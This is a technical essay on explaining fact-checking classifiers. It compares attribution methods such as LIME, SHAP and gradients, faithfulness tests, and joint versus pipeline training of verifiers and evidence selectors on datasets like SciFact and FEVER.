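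An explainer trained to imitate Shapley values can be wrong because it imitates them poorly or because the values themselves describe the verifier poorly. But its training targets come from the verifier's behaviour.

Gold evidence comes from annotators instead. An explainer trained on it would read the claim and the abstract and learn to mark the sentences that people marked. For the invented abstract, it would probably mark B and C. If the verifier were replaced with one that ignores the abstract and outputs REFUTES whenever a claim contains the word "worsens", the explainer would still mark B and C, because neither its training nor its input included anything about the verifier.

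Giving the explainer access to the verifier's internal vectors, as Mohapatra's added head does, only partly solves this. The evidence can then change with the verifier, but training still rewards agreement with the annotators. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, notes that a classifier trained on a model's vectors shows which information can be read from them, not which information the model uses. The vectors may contain enough information to locate B even if the label head doesn't use that information.

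Such an explainer can still show a fact-checker where in a paper to look. But it works as a separate search tool, and its results may agree with the verdict for unrelated reasons.

### How well the methods did on BERT

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared gradient methods (but not integrated gradients), deletion of single words, Shapley sampling and LIME. They used three tasks: classifying the relation between two sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the sentiment of tweets. For each task, they trained BERT and two older kinds of network, with five random seeds each.

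To measure faithfulness, they masked the highest-scoring 10% of words, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and recorded how well the model still performed. If an explainer has found the words that matter, performance drops early and the area under the curve is small. These are the areas for BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input × gradient, vector length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
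| Input × gradient, average | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Deletion of single words | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

Gradient methods did best on the two tasks with short texts, but input × gradient did so only when the program reduced each token's vector to one number by taking its length. When the program averaged the vector's values instead, input × gradient did about as well as chance. Plain gradients scored about 38 on sentence pairs and 39 on tweets either way. The choice between length and averaging is a small programming decision that a reader of the highlighted text would never see.

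On film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens, no method clearly beat random scores, and several did worse. A long review tends to contain many words that express the same opinion, so masking the top-ranked ones leaves plenty of others. This may explain why good rankings helped so little, but not why some methods did worse than random scores. The test set had only 199 reviews, and results varied a lot between the five BERT models, so the exact order of the methods on this task is unreliable.

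Atanasova and colleagues also compared the scores with words that people had marked, and the results often differed from those of the faithfulness test. On film reviews, the plain gradient method matched the marked words more than twice as well as random scores did (0.188 against 0.079 in mean average precision), but its faithfulness was at chance level. On sentence pairs, deletion matched people better than LIME did but was less faithful. In both cases, choosing an explainer by its agreement with people would have led to a poor choice.

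The gradient methods also took by far the least computation. For BERT on film reviews, deletion took about 120 times as much, LIME 750 times and Shapley sampling 4,500 times.

This ranking is hard to generalise. In the FEVER comparison by DeYoung and colleagues, LIME was far ahead and gradients did poorly. The two studies differ in tasks, verifiers and scoring. A more basic problem, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017, is that an explainer may fail a deletion test because it is flawed, because the verifier behaves strangely, or because deletion creates unnatural texts. They could find no experiment that separated these causes, so they argued from mathematical properties instead, but those properties don't guarantee faithfulness either.

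Madsen and colleagues deal with the unnatural texts by training their language model, Steerling-8B, on texts with randomly masked words, so that inputs with masked words resemble its training data. This makes deletion tests more meaningful, but it doesn't help with an existing verifier because it requires training a model for the purpose.

Tests on newer transformers have not settled how explainers rank. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested explainers on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 by replacing sentences in the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, in order of the sentences' scores. The paper's graph-based approach improved on five existing methods in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, but the replacement tokens raise the same worry about unnatural texts. For features inside a language model, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness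 of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 between SHAP's importance scores and the effects of changing the features directly.

### Individual pieces of evidence in fact-checking

*Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking* (Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) applies LIME and SHAP to whole pieces of evidence, such as a sentence or a table cell. It keeps the claim fixed and varies only which pieces the verifier receives. The four datasets, one of them in two versions, mix gold evidence with irrelevant material. The verifiers included a fine-tuned RoBERTa, the cross-stitch model of Atanasova and colleagues, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

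Bussotti and colleagues first tested whether the scores separate gold evidence from noise. They counted a piece of evidence as useful if it scored above a threshold, which they set using gold evidence from 100 training claims. The cross-stitch model has its own evidence output, trained together with the label. LIME and SHAP, applied to the same model, outperformed that output in 13 of 15 comparisons. The researchers conclude that the model contained information about which evidence was useful that its own evidence output did not capture.

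The result gives limited support to explainers added afterwards. Part of the advantage may come from the threshold, which the researchers tuned separately for each dataset, verifier and explainer. The test also measures agreement with gold evidence, not faithfulness. Still, agreement is more informative here than for an explainer trained on gold evidence, because LIME and SHAP scores are based on changes in the verifier's output. They can match the annotators' choices well only if the gold pieces and the noise affect that output differently. Poor agreement could be due to either the verifier or the explainer.

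Besides a score for each piece of evidence, LIME and SHAP return a baseline, the part of the prediction that no piece accounts for. When RoBERTa predicted REFUTES on the two-label version of FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia text and tables, most of the score came from useful evidence. When it predicted SUPPORTS, usually only the baseline was clearly different from zero. The model may have output SUPPORTS whenever it detected no evidence against the claim. On AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims, the baseline dominated for every label.

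An interface that always highlights the top-scoring sentence would show one next to every SUPPORTS verdict, even when the verdict hardly depended on any sentence. Showing the baseline and the scores would warn the reader of such cases, although Bussotti and colleagues caution that the baseline mixes the effect of the claim with the model's general tendencies.

They also ran integrated gradients with RoBERTa on FEVEROUS, where LIME and SHAP agreed better with gold evidence. They present this as a check on one dataset and one verifier, not as a general ranking. They averaged the integrated gradients word scores within each piece, which may dilute the effect of a single decisive word.

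Explaining one RoBERTa verdict took a few seconds with 500 altered copies. Llama needed tens of seconds even with 100, and the researchers treat the Llama scores as rough indications. The same trade-off between speed and reliability limits other work on language models. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) gives the number of passes SHAP needs as the main reason few people have used it on language-model classifiers. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports that earlier work with SHAP covered only about 100 examples, while a LIME-based variant reached tens of thousands.

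Bussotti and colleagues considered it impractical to make hundreds of calls per claim to models available only through a paid interface, so they computed no LIME or SHAP scores for GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instead, they used the evidence that these models listed themselves. This evidence matched the gold evidence well, with Claude's matching best overall, but the comparison cannot show whether the listed evidence determined the verdict.

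## Does training both together raise or lower accuracy?

Joint training can raise or lower accuracy because it changes the encoder's weights, which a post-hoc explainer does not. Gold evidence indicates which parts of a document matter, so training on it may improve label predictions, especially when there are few labelled examples. But the encoder then has to serve two tasks, and the sentences annotators marked may not be the ones that best predict the label.

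Some researchers compare a joint model with a similar model trained only on labels, which comes close to isolating the effect of the extra task. Others compare it with a select-then-predict pipeline, whose verifier also reads less text. If the joint model beats the pipeline, the reason may be the shared training or the additional text it reads.

### Joint training against labels alone

Atanasova and colleagues tested their joint cross-stitch model on LIAR-PLUS, a dataset of PolitiFact claims and articles. It has 10,146 claims for training and 1,255 for testing. They trained two other models for comparison, one to predict only the rating and one to select only the explanation. All three used DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. The rating-only model reached a macro F1 of 0.313 over the six ratings, and the joint model reached 0.323.

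A gain of one point is too small to show whether joint training helps, because the sampling error of an accuracy near 32% on 1,255 test claims is about 1.3 points. The joint model also has additional layers and a slightly different dropout rate (a setting that limits overfitting), so the explanation task is not the only difference. There was plenty of room to improve, since a rating model that read the fact-checkers' own short justification instead of the article reached 0.443.

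The explanations, by contrast, scored slightly lower with joint training. Atanasova and colleagues scored them with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an explanation shares with the human justification. The explanation-only model scored 35.70 and the joint model 35.13. The researchers suspect that the joint model had begun to select sentences that mattered for the rating but didn't match the wording of the justification. In one of their examples, the claim was that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The explanation-only model mostly restated the claim several times. The joint model included the sentence a reader needs, which reports that 699,924 trial modifications, slightly more than half, had been cancelled.

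To test this suspicion, three annotators ranked the joint model's explanation, the explanation-only model's explanation and the human justification from first to third for 40 claims. On coverage of the important points, the joint model's average rank was 1.68 and the explanation-only model's was 1.89 (lower is better), and all three annotators preferred the joint model. On overall quality, the averages were 1.90 and 2.03, but one annotator preferred the explanation-only model. Agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.26 for coverage and 0.32 for overall quality.

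In another test, two annotators judged from each explanation alone whether the claim was true or false. Both were correct for 30% of the joint model's explanations and 24% of the explanation-only model's. If the sample was 80 explanations per model, which would fit these percentages, the difference is only five explanations. I therefore take the human results as weak evidence that ROUGE underrated the joint model, not as proof that its explanations were better.

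Cekinel and Karagoz (2024), in *Explaining Veracity Predictions with Evidence Summarization*, ran a similar comparison with larger models that summarize the evidence instead of selecting sentences. An encoder reads the claim and the evidence, a small head predicts the label, and a decoder writes the summary. The models were T5 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. The datasets were PUBHEALTH, which contains health claims with justifications by journalists, and e-FEVER, a part of FEVER with reference summaries written by GPT-3.

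| Model and dataset | Label score, labels only | Label score, joint | ROUGE-1, explanations only | ROUGE-1, joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT, LIAR-PLUS | 31.3 | 32.3 | 35.7 | 35.1 |
| T5, PUBHEALTH | 61.1 | 60.9 | 30.9 | 32.6 |
| Flan-T5, PUBHEALTH | 61.4 | 65.2 | 33.5 | 32.4 |
| T5, e-FEVER | 73.6 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| Flan-T5, e-FEVER | 78.9 | 79.9 | 68.8 | 66.8 |

The label scores are macro F1, except on e-FEVER, where they are accuracy over three labels. Joint training raised the label score in four of the five rows, usually by one or two points. In three of those four rows, the explanations got slightly worse. The balance between label and explanation quality depends partly on the weights of the two losses. When Cekinel and Karagoz adjusted these weights automatically during training, Flan-T5 on e-FEVER scored 79.0 for labels and 68.8 for summaries, nearly the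 same scores as the two separate models.

Cekinel and Karagoz report only each model's best result from their validation experiments, and they mention that results fluctuated widely with some training settings. Flan-T5's gain of 3.8 points on PUBHEALTH is the largest in the table, but T5, with the same architecture and data, gained nothing.

*Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (Jafari and Allan, 2024) adds the task of deciding which of several short facts are important for the claim. A language model writes the facts from the evidence, and a similarity score, rather than a person, determines which are important. With full training data, adding this task to MultiVerS raised F1 from 60.6 to 61.2 on HealthVer and left it at 70.4 on SciFact. On SciFact-Open, a related test set with a much larger collection of papers, F1 fell from 65.0 to 61.1. With 45 training examples, a plain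 Longformer gained nine points on HealthVer and lost four on SciFact. The facts were also added to the model's input, so the gains can't be credited to the extra task alone.

### ParagraphJoint against its own pipeline

Li and colleagues built a pipeline version of ParagraphJoint, with separate models for selecting evidence and predicting the label. They compared the two on the 300 development claims of SciFact. In one test the models received only abstracts known to contain evidence. In the other they had to cope with the results of a search, most of which are irrelevant to the claim. All scores are F1:

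| What counts as correct | Abstracts given: pipeline | Abstracts given: joint | With search: pipeline | With search: joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | 76.6 | 79.8 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| Label, backed by correct evidence | 72.1 | 73.3 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Evidence sentences | 71.2 | 68.8 | 59.7 | 64.7 |
| Evidence sentences with the correct label | 62.3 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 55.2 |

When the abstracts were provided, the joint model was better at predicting labels but worse at finding evidence. When they had to be found by search, it was five points better at finding evidence and about as good at predicting labels. Li and colleagues conclude that joint training helps when combined with *negative sampling*, which means adding irrelevant abstracts to the training data so that the model learns to reject them. They used 12 such abstracts per claim.

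The paper lists this setting for the joint model but doesn't state whether the pipeline had it too. If it didn't, the sampling could explain the joint model's lead on search results. The pipeline seems to have had some training of this kind, because its label precision fell only from 81.6 to 77.6 when it had to use search results, while that of VeriSci, an older pipeline, fell from 89.6 to 56.4. A model that had never learned to reject irrelevant abstracts would probably have produced many more false positives. This evidence is indirect, though, and the comparison is also weakened because Li and colleagues tuned their models on the same 300 claims they used to compare them.

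Letting the evidence selector read whole abstracts made a clearer difference than joint training. VeriSci, which judges each sentence separately, reached an evidence F1 of 65.3 when the abstracts were given. Li and colleagues' pipeline, which encodes the whole abstract at once, reached 71.2 without joint training.

### MultiVerS with few and many examples

Wadden and colleagues separated the effects of training and of missing text more carefully. They compared three arrangements, all based on Longformer:

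- The joint model is MultiVerS itself. It reads the whole abstract to predict the label.
- The pipeline has two encoders. One learns only to select evidence. The other learns to predict the label from gold sentences, and in use it reads the sentences that the selector picked.
- The hybrid uses the trained weights of the joint model but runs them as a pipeline. It learned from whole abstracts, but in use it must predict the label from the selected sentences alone.

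All three first trained on FEVER and on biomedical data from other tasks. They then trained on no examples from the target dataset, on 45, or on all of them. The table shows F1 for labels:

| Target examples | Dataset | Joint | Pipeline | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | SciFact | 46.7 | 22.5 | 28.3 |
| None | HealthVer | 30.7 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| None | COVIDFact | 47.2 | 19.0 | 26.7 |
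| 45 | SciFact | 63.3 | 53.0 | 56.2 |
| 45 | HealthVer | 54.7 | 52.8 | 46.7 |
| 45 | COVIDFact | 69.7 | 68.3 | 59.3 |
| All | SciFact | 72.5 | 70.9 | 60.3 |
| All | HealthVer | 77.6 | 78.4 | 70.6 |
| All | COVIDFact | 77.3 | 77.6 | 73.3 |

Without target examples, the joint model was far ahead of the pipeline, by 24 points on SciFact. Comparing both with the hybrid shows roughly where that lead came from. The joint model beat the hybrid by 18 points, and because the two have identical weights, that gap is due to how the model runs. The hybrid beat the pipeline by the other 6 points, which reflect differences in training.

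The joint model has an advantage at inference because it can predict a label without first selecting evidence. A selector that wasn't trained on the target dataset often selects no sentences. In a pipeline, the verifier then has no input, and the system misses the abstract. MultiVerS can still output SUPPORTS or REFUTES and show its highest-scoring sentence. Wadden and colleagues accordingly attribute the joint model's advantage to better recall. The smaller difference from training probably comes from the paper titles used as claims, for which the pipeline had only unreliable substitute evidence.

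With 45 examples, the joint model still led by ten points on SciFact but by less than two on the other datasets. With all examples, the joint model and the pipeline were within two points of each other on every dataset, and the pipeline was slightly ahead on HealthVer and COVIDFact. On COVIDFact, the pipeline was also four points better at predicting the evidence sentences (47.7 against 43.7).

Once there was enough data, the choice of encoder and the use of additional training data affected accuracy more than joint training did. On SciFact, replacing Longformer with RoBERTa, which cuts off long abstracts, lowered the joint model's F1 from 72.5 to 67.6. Leaving out the training on other datasets lowered it to 63.3. A developer with about a thousand labelled claims would gain more from getting these two right than from choosing between a joint model and a pipeline.

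None of the three arrangements is a verifier that reads the whole abstract and trains only on labels. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of predicting labels without first selecting evidence, but does not show whether the evidence loss itself made the labels more accurate.

### Evidence that needs its context

The close result with full data is surprising, because the pipeline's verifier never reads the rest of the abstract. Wadden and colleagues looked for an explanation in the 128 SciFact cases that their annotator sorted by whether the gold evidence was enough on its own.

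| Arrangement | F1, evidence sufficient alone (82 cases) | F1, evidence needs context (46 cases) | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 84.5 | 72.7 | 14.0% |
| Pipeline | 90.7 | 70.0 | 22.8% |
| Hybrid | 68.7 | 23.1 | 66.4% |

The joint model's performance dropped least where context was needed, as its design would suggest. But its drop was smaller partly because it started lower. The pipeline was six points better where the evidence was sufficient on its own, possibly because the rest of the abstract is a distraction when the verifier needs only one or two sentences.

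The counts implied by the precision and recall figures are small. Of the 46 cases that needed context, the joint model and the pipeline each labelled 28 correctly. The joint model gave a wrong SUPPORTS or REFUTES in 3 cases and the pipeline in 6. Both output NOT ENOUGH INFO in the rest. The joint model's advantage on these cases is therefore three fewer wrong verdicts, which is in the expected direction but could easily be chance.

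The hybrid's result is harder to attribute to chance. It labelled only 6 of the 46 cases correctly and output NOT ENOUGH INFO for the other 40. Wadden and colleagues consider NOT ENOUGH INFO the right response for those 40, since the selected sentences were insufficient, although the F1 score counts it as an error. They conclude that the pipeline had learned to give verdicts on insufficient evidence.

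The pipeline's training explains how this could happen. For an example like the ibuprofen claim, its verifier receives the claim, the label REFUTES and a gold sentence that doesn't mention COVID-19. It can lower its loss only by treating the sentence as if it were about COVID-19. After many such examples, it treats any selected sentence as being about the claim's topic. This usually works on test data, where the abstracts with evidence are about the claim. But the same verifier could predict the wrong label for an abstract about ibuprofen and back pain, and a test set with few such abstracts wouldn't reveal the problem.

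Part of the hybrid's tendency to withhold verdicts has a simpler explanation. It was trained on whole abstracts and then given only one or two isolated sentences, and this mismatch alone could push it towards NOT ENOUGH INFO. When the evidence was sufficient, the hybrid still withheld a verdict in 33 of 82 cases (about 40%), compared with 3 for the joint model. Missing context can't explain those 33 cases. The hybrid's rate rose to 87% when the evidence was insufficient, so missing context did affect it but wasn't the only cause.

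### Experts disagree about evidence

All of these systems learn from gold evidence, but Wadden and colleagues found that two experts agreed much less on the evidence sentences (an F1 of 67.4) than on the labels.

Such disagreement can arise without either expert making a mistake, because abstracts often report a result and then restate it as a conclusion. In the invented ibuprofen abstract, sentence B gives the result and sentence C the conclusion. If one expert marks only B and the other only C, they agree completely about the claim but score zero for agreement on the evidence.

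On the same measure, MultiVerS reached 75.0 and VerT5erini 69.8, both above the agreement between the experts. A model can score higher than an expert without choosing better evidence, because training on many annotated abstracts can teach it the habits that annotators tend to share, such as preferring conclusions to results, while a single expert also has personal habits. On labels, the best system scored 81.7, well below the experts' 89.1.

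A difference of three or four points in evidence F1, like those between joint models and pipelines, is therefore hard to interpret. The higher-scoring system may find more of the sentences that justify the label, or it may only be better at guessing which of two equally good sentences the annotator marked. During training, the annotator's arbitrary choice adds noise to the evidence loss in both designs, and in a pipeline it also determines what text the verifier learns from.

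### Detectors that write explanations

Since 2025, much of the work on joint training has moved to detectors that decide whether a document supports a claim written by a language model. Several recent detectors also write an explanation.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to write a chain of reasoning, then a short explanation for the user, and then a yes-or-no verdict on whether a claim agrees with its document. (They call such a claim "faithful", but they don't use the word for an explanation that reflects how a model works.) The model first learns to imitate examples written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger model. Reinforcement learning then gives it separate rewards for a correct verdict, the right format and a good explanation. An explanation counts as good if a Llama model without this training reaches the correct verdict after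 reading the document, the claim and the explanation.

The full system reached an average macro F1 of 86.4 over 12 test sets, compared with 79.1 for the same base model trained on labels alone. Unlike the label-only model, the full system also learned from DeepSeek's reasoning, filtered data and reinforcement learning, so the seven-point gain cannot all be credited to the explanations.

The narrower ablations had much smaller effects. Without the reward for explanations, the average fell only from 86.4 to 85.7. The reward helped on seven test sets, hurt on four and made no difference on one. Removing it affected the explanations more, lowering GPT-4.1's score for their readability, helpfulness and informativeness from 90.4 to 84.7.

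Si and colleagues also varied what the model imitated in the first stage, before any reinforcement learning:

| What the model learned to write before the verdict | Average macro F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning and explanation | 82.6 |
| Reasoning only | 81.2 |
| Explanation only | 75.8 |

Adding explanations to the reasoning gained 1.4 points, about as much as joint training gained in the older encoders. Explanations without reasoning did worse than labels alone (75.8 against 79.1), although the label-only model trained on over four times as many examples. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the long reasoning, which Si and colleagues found to be a poor explanation for users.

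Asking a model for an explanation without training it to give one also changed little. When Si and colleagues added this request to the prompts of larger models, GPT-4o went from 76.1 to 75.7, GPT-4.1 from 83.0 to 84.0 and GPT-5.2 from 86.1 to 86.0. Among the models with reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost the most, falling from 84.4 to 82.2.

*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) compared fine-tuning with and without explanations on a different task, rating how natural a text sounds. For a Mistral model trained on one set of chatbot conversations, fine-tuning with explanations led to smaller errors on five of seven test sets and larger errors on the other two.

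Training on a second task can also lower accuracy. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a detector that adds a small trainable component to a language model. When this component was trained to write correctly formatted tool calls as well as the label, its accuracy at detecting unsupported output fell by 8%. Formatting has little to do with whether a claim is supported, so this result doesn't show that training on explanations would lower accuracy too.

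A developer can't count on training a language model on labels alone and then prompting it for explanations. *TLRD* (2026), which covers predictions from tables, reports that models fine-tuned only on labels were sometimes competitive but almost completely lost the ability to explain themselves. Many gave no explanation when asked for one. When the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had to explain its predictions on a dataset of dating profiles, its macro F1 dropped to 49.0, below its score before any fine-tuning.

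The explanations in the training data usually come from another language model, because few datasets include any. *HuDEx* (2025) and *CLSGen* (2026) describe the same safeguard that Si and colleagues use. The generating model also predicts the label, and the developers keep its explanation only if that label is correct. In *HuDEx*, 93.7% of the labels were correct. Si and colleagues discarded far more examples, 14,258 of 35,554, for wrong labels alone. The discarded examples probably include many of the hardest cases, which a label-only model could still have used. The filter still raised the average score by 2.9 points.

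### Better labels without faithful evidence

Neither a rise in accuracy nor the lack of one shows whether a joint model bases its labels on the sentences it selects as evidence. Accuracy may rise because the evidence loss has taught the encoder something general, such as how biomedical abstracts report a negative finding. The label head can use this knowledge while relying on a sentence that the evidence head rejects, and accuracy would rise just as much as if it had relied on the evidence.

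The explanation reward in *FaithLens* also doesn't test whether the detector used the reasons in its explanation. A detector could reach its verdict through a shortcut, such as the style of the claim, and still earn the full reward by writing an explanation that leads the weaker model to the same verdict. The reward does make explanations more useful to a reader who wants to check the verdict.

Among the accuracy experiments, the hybrid of Wadden and colleagues comes closest to testing faithfulness. It takes a joint model, keeps only the sentences that the model selected, and checks whether the label stays the same. This is a coarse sufficiency test that compares labels instead of probabilities. On SciFact with full training data, F1 fell from 72.5 to 60.3, so the labels often depended on text outside the evidence. It is unclear how often, because the hybrid's predictions were also cautious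 on short inputs in general.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) measured faithfulness before and after training. Training on the correct labels often changed faithfulness by less than 0.01 or lowered it. Training on explanations constructed to fit the model's own predictions raised it in most settings, by 0.09 to 0.29 for a model with 13 billion parameters.

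## Does a shared encoder make the evidence faithful?

In a joint model, the evidence head and the label head use the same vectors. If the label head bases REFUTES on a certain sentence, the encoder must have put that sentence's content into the vectors, where the evidence head can use it too. Chan and colleagues therefore expect a shared encoder to improve faithfulness, because it gives the evidence component more access to information about how the verifier reaches its label. Sharing may also help the label head, because the evidence loss trains the encoder to represent which sentences bear on the claim, and this should make those sentences easier for the label head to use.

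A shared encoder gives the label and evidence heads the same vectors, but training doesn't require them to use the same information in those vectors. The label loss rewards accuracy, and the evidence loss rewards agreement with annotators. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) note in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that a large model could learn both tasks well without relying on shared information.

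### A shortcut label with the right evidence

A joint model can learn the same shortcut as the verifier imagined earlier, which output REFUTES whenever a claim contained the word "worsens". Take the invented abstract again, with sentence A on ACE2 and the findings in B and C. Suppose that there are only two labels, SUPPORTS and REFUTES, and that nearly every training claim with that word is false. An encoder could then learn two features:

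- u, at the start token, is 1 if the claim contains "worsens" and 0 if not.
- v, at each separator, is 1 if the sentence before it reports a finding on the claim's topic and 0 if not.

The label head computes p(REFUTES) = σ(4u − 2) and the evidence head computes p(evidence) = σ(4v − 2), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For the ibuprofen claim, u is 1, so the label head gives REFUTES a probability of 0.88. The evidence head gives sentences B and C 0.88 and sentence A 0.12. The label is correct, the evidence is what an annotator would mark, and both losses are small.

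Replacing "worsens" with "aggravates" doesn't change the claim's meaning, but u drops to 0 and the label flips to SUPPORTS, while the evidence stays the same. If someone instead rewrote B and C to report that the ibuprofen patients did worse, the original claim would still get REFUTES.

The model's label depends only on the claim, which stays in the input in both tests. Deleting B and C therefore leaves the probability at 0.88, and the resulting comprehensiveness score of 0 shows that the model doesn't rely on them. Keeping only B and C also leaves the probability at 0.88, which gives a sufficiency score of 0. That score looks ideal, so sufficiency doesn't reveal the problem.

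### Do the label and the explanation respond to the same things?

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a link between label and explanation in a model that shares more than an encoder. They fine-tuned T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters, to write a label and then an explanation in its own words. They used E-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and two versions of CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. Because the explanations are free text, the results apply to evidence heads only by analogy.

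In one test they added random noise to the input vectors in increasing steps. If the label broke down at one noise level and the explanation at a very different one, the two could not be strongly linked. They scored each explanation by how much it helped another model find the correct answer. On the first version of CoS-E, label accuracy fell most steeply between noise variances of 15 and 20, and the explanations reached their lowest score at 20. For example, when asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" and gave a relevant explanation up to a variance of 15. At 20 it no longer gave a usable answer, and the explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

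This is a weak test, because noise strong enough to produce gibberish will disrupt two mechanisms even if they are unrelated. The shortcut model might well pass it, since noise that obscures the word "worsens" would probably also obscure sentence B. Some of the collapse also came from formatting, because at high noise levels T5 stopped writing the marker that separates the label from the explanation, and the researchers then counted the label as wrong.

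Their other test is harder to pass. They used gradients to find the input words that mattered most for the label and, separately, those that mattered most for the explanation. They then masked the top 10, 20 or 30% of words, retrained the model on the masked texts, and measured the effect on the *other* output. On all three datasets, masking the words important for the explanation lowered label accuracy more than masking random words did, and masking the words important for the label damaged the explanations more than random masking did. Label accuracy fell even further when they masked the words most important for the label itself, so the two sets of important words overlapped only partially.

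The shortcut model would fail this test, because masking "worsens" would not change which sentences it marks, and masking the words of B and C would not change its label. But random words are an easy baseline to beat. In the hamburger question, "friends" matters for almost any task and "a" for almost none, so even two separate mechanisms would agree to some extent. Wiegreffe and colleagues present both tests as necessary conditions for faithfulness, not as proof of it.

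### Does the explanation help an observer predict the label?

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang et al., 2020) starts from the idea that a good explanation of a model should help an observer predict the model's output. But an explanation can also do this just by revealing the answer. For example, one question asked what runners are prone to after pushing themselves too hard, and "exhaustion" was one of the choices. A model's explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted".

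Their measure, LAS, controls for such leakage. Write x for the input, ŷ for the model's output and ê for its explanation. The observer, itself a trained T5 model, tries to predict ŷ from x and ê together, from x alone and from ê alone. Each attempt counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An explanation leaks if the observer succeeds from ê alone. Then

LAS₁ = average of (success with x and ê − success with x) over leaking explanations

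LAS₀ = the same average over non-leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

In an invented example, 80 of 100 explanations leak. For these 80, the observer is right 60 times from the input alone and 76 times with the explanation, a gain of 20 percentage points. For the 20 that don't leak, it is right 12 times without the explanation and 11 times with it, a loss of 5 points. The gain over all 100 cases is 15 points, but LAS is 7.5 because it gives the two groups equal weight despite their different sizes.

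Hase and colleagues compared multi-task models, in which one T5 learns both to answer and to explain, with serial models, in which one T5 writes the explanation and a second T5 answers from the explanation and the input. Each design had a version that explains from the input alone and one that also conditions the explanation on an answer. The table gives the average LAS over three random seeds, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

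| Design | E-SNLI | CoS-E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-task, explains from the input | −8.7 (−15.8 to −4.7) | −5.3 (−7.1 to −3.5) |
| Multi-task, explains a given answer | 2.9 (2.1 to 4.3) | 1.8 (−1.3 to 6.3) |
| Serial, explains from the input | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.8) |
| Serial, explains a given answer | 5.6 (4.9 to 6.7) | 10.3 (7.2 to 13.4) |
| Human explanations | 3.8 (1.7 to 5.3) | 15.5 (14.7 to 16.2) |

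The multi-task model that explains from the input alone is the closest to MultiVerS, since neither output depends on the other. Its scores are negative for every seed, mainly because its non-leaking explanations misled the observer. Shared weights were not enough to make the explanation fit the answer. The parallel with MultiVerS is imperfect because the T5 model's input starts with a word that indicates the task. Its encoder can therefore produce different vectors for answering and explaining, whereas MultiVerS uses one set of vectors for both.

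The serial models did better than the matching multi-task models for every seed on both datasets. In the serial design, though, the answering model reads the explanation, so the explanation is more likely to be related to the prediction. The result therefore doesn't show that separation itself helps.

LAS is also only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation can help an observer predict a label without describing how the model arrived at it. The scores are noisy on E-SNLI because even human explanations leak about 97% of the time, which leaves few examples for the half of the score that depends on non-leaking ones. When three of the researchers acted as the observer for 600 examples, their scores for individual examples correlated only moderately with the automatic ones (0.29).

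A later comparison favoured the single model. Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, trained one language model to generate both an explanation and an answer. In their modular system, a frozen language model wrote the explanation and a second, fine-tuned model used it to answer. To test faithfulness, they replaced each explanation with one from a different question and measured how much performance fell. On two sets of commonsense questions, the single model depended more on its explanations and had higher LAS scores.

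Yeo and colleagues suggest that a single model can better align its explanation with its answer, but they compared a model trained to write explanations for the task with a frozen explainer that had no such training. The answering model may have learned to ignore unhelpful text. In Hase and colleagues' experiment, where the separate explainer also learned from human explanations, the serial design did better. Together, the two studies give no good reason to think that sharing a model makes explanations faithful.

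### UNIREX: training for faithfulness directly

If ordinary joint training doesn't connect the two outputs, a developer can add the connection to the loss. Hase and colleagues tried this by rewarding their multi-task models for explanations that helped the observer without leaking. With their more stable training method, only one of four LAS scores improved significantly. UNIREX uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead. It minimises

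L = L_label + α_c · L_comp + α_s · L_suff + α_p · L_rationale

The first and last terms are familiar from MultiVerS, except that the evidence here consists of tokens rather than sentences. The other two penalise unfaithful evidence, and the α values set the weights. With CE for the cross-entropy loss of the verifier on the correct label, and with x and e as before,

L_comp = max(−m, CE(x) − CE(x without e)) + m

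L_suff = max(−m′, CE(e alone) − CE(x)) + m′

The margins m and m′ limit how much their terms can lower the total loss. Without m, the model could lower it indefinitely by making ever worse predictions on texts without the evidence.

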